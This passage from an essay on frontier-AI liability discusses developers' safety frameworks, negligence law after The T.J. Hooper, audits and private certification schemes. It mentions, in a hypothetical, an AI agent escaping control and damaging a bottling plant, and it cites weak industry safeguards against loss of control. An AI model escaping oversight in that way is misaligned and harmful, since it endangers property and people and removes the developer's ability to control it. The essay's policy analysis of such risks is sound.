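The new state laws add to the incentive by penalising large developers that break their own frameworks. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. In May 2026 OpenAI published its own document for legal compliance, the Frontier Governance Framework, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026).

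A company may have a legitimate reason to keep separate documents, since statutes define catastrophic risk in ways that may not suit its internal planning. But separate documents also let the company advertise one set of promises and face penalties only for breaking the other. A plaintiff could still quote both in a negligence case.

Vague promises are poor evidence that leading developers want to raise rivals' costs. A company with that aim would publish a precise, expensive practice that courts could impose on others. The plant's expert can hold the forty-person lab to very little in a framework full of "may" and "as appropriate". Such wording fits better with a wish to avoid liability.

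Even the wording "we expect to" can free a company from an obligation. OpenAI's 2025 framework said the company expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first such model and still linked to the 2025 framework. The delay may have done no harm, because OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework, and it required stronger safeguards for Astra. But a court would not enforce the 2025 statement as a promise, because it only described what OpenAI expected to do.

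### How far courts can correct a lagging industry

*The T.J. Hooper* should prevent companies from excusing their carelessness on the grounds that their whole industry is careless. The rule works best for precautions that a jury can understand. Jurors don't need to know how a model works to decide that a company should have tested the version it released instead of relying on tests of an older one. They can also understand why a company should keep the logs it had promised to keep.

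Technical thresholds are much harder to judge, because experts may disagree about which test score should have stopped a release. Without an example as clear as the tug line that had radios, a judge must choose between the experts without knowing who is right, and may fall back on common practice because it seems neutral.

SaferAI's median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6 per cent, and most companies described research plans instead of actual precautions. If an agent escaped and damaged the bottling plant, the owner might have no developer's practice to cite as an example of what should have been done. The owner would then have to prove from the formula alone that a precaution nobody uses was worth its cost.

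The people best able to testify about custom tend to be current or former employees of leading developers, and may take those companies' practice for granted. A court could appoint its own expert, but would have to find one with recent experience and no stake in the outcome.

Occasional verdicts would not be enough to make the five labs at the start restore their filters. Even without price competition, restoring its filter saves a lab money only if the lab expects to pay for at least two-thirds of the damage the filter would prevent. Settlements count towards that share, but harm to victims who never learn which model was involved does not. A single large verdict could still change the industry if it concerned a simple precaution and every insurer read about it.

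### Minimum rules, audits and private certifiers

If a public minimum requires every lab to run the filter, none can win customers by dropping it, so each pays $400,000 and outsiders are safer. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if outside bodies decided whether developers' safety arguments were good enough. ARI goes further and wants government to set and enforce mandatory standards.

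The rule has to be worth obeying. Gallagher doubts that California's maximum penalty of $1 million deters the largest companies. It would not deter a company that saved $5 million by skipping a promised test, even if the company was certain to be caught. The rule's content also matters. A minimum that names particular tests may be out of date within a year, while one that requires "adequate" tests leaves experts to decide what is adequate. A minimum that applied to the forty-person lab could create the same burden this hypothesis describes, unless it covered only the few precautions that matter most for that kind of model.

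Independent audits would also help courts by showing what companies do, so the expert in the bottling-plant case could testify about that rather than about what companies had promised. But an auditor who checks a company against its own vague framework will usually find that it complied. Anthropic commissions a review roughly once a year, limited to whether it followed its main procedures. Gallagher contrasts this with financial auditing, where a separate board under a federal regulator writes the accounting rules, rather than the companies themselves.

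*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of a model. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and wants certifiers to compete over technical standards, ways of checking compliance, and cost.

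Competition among certifiers might produce better tests, but developers might choose the least demanding certifier. Charlie Bullock predicted that developers would do the same with the evaluators in Anthropic's leaked bill. Ball anticipated this race to the bottom and included safeguards against it, with government overseeing the certifiers. Much would depend on whether the government noticed a lax certifier before an accident happened.

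A certifier could also become too dependent on its largest clients. Suppose three leading developers each pay it $10 million a year and 20 small ones each pay $100,000. The three would supply $30 million of its $32 million in revenue, and could press for lenient rules or for rules that suit companies with large security teams. Ball expects the practices of frontier firms to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry. If sued, a small lab that could not afford certification might therefore face an expert witness who described the certified standard as normal care, while its larger competitors were protected from similar claims.

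The liability protection would also remove the remedy in *The T.J. Hooper*. If a certified developer's model had written the worm, the plant's owner could not ask a jury to decide whether the certifier's whole approach had fallen behind, because the claim would concern a customer's misuse. ARI opposes any rule that grants immunity or a presumption against liability for compliance alone.

A compromise would let juries treat certification as evidence of care without making it a complete defence. Fewer developers would volunteer for certification, since it would protect them less. But a certifier whose clients kept losing in court would have reason to raise its standards, and insurers would have reason to ask which certifier a developer had chosen.
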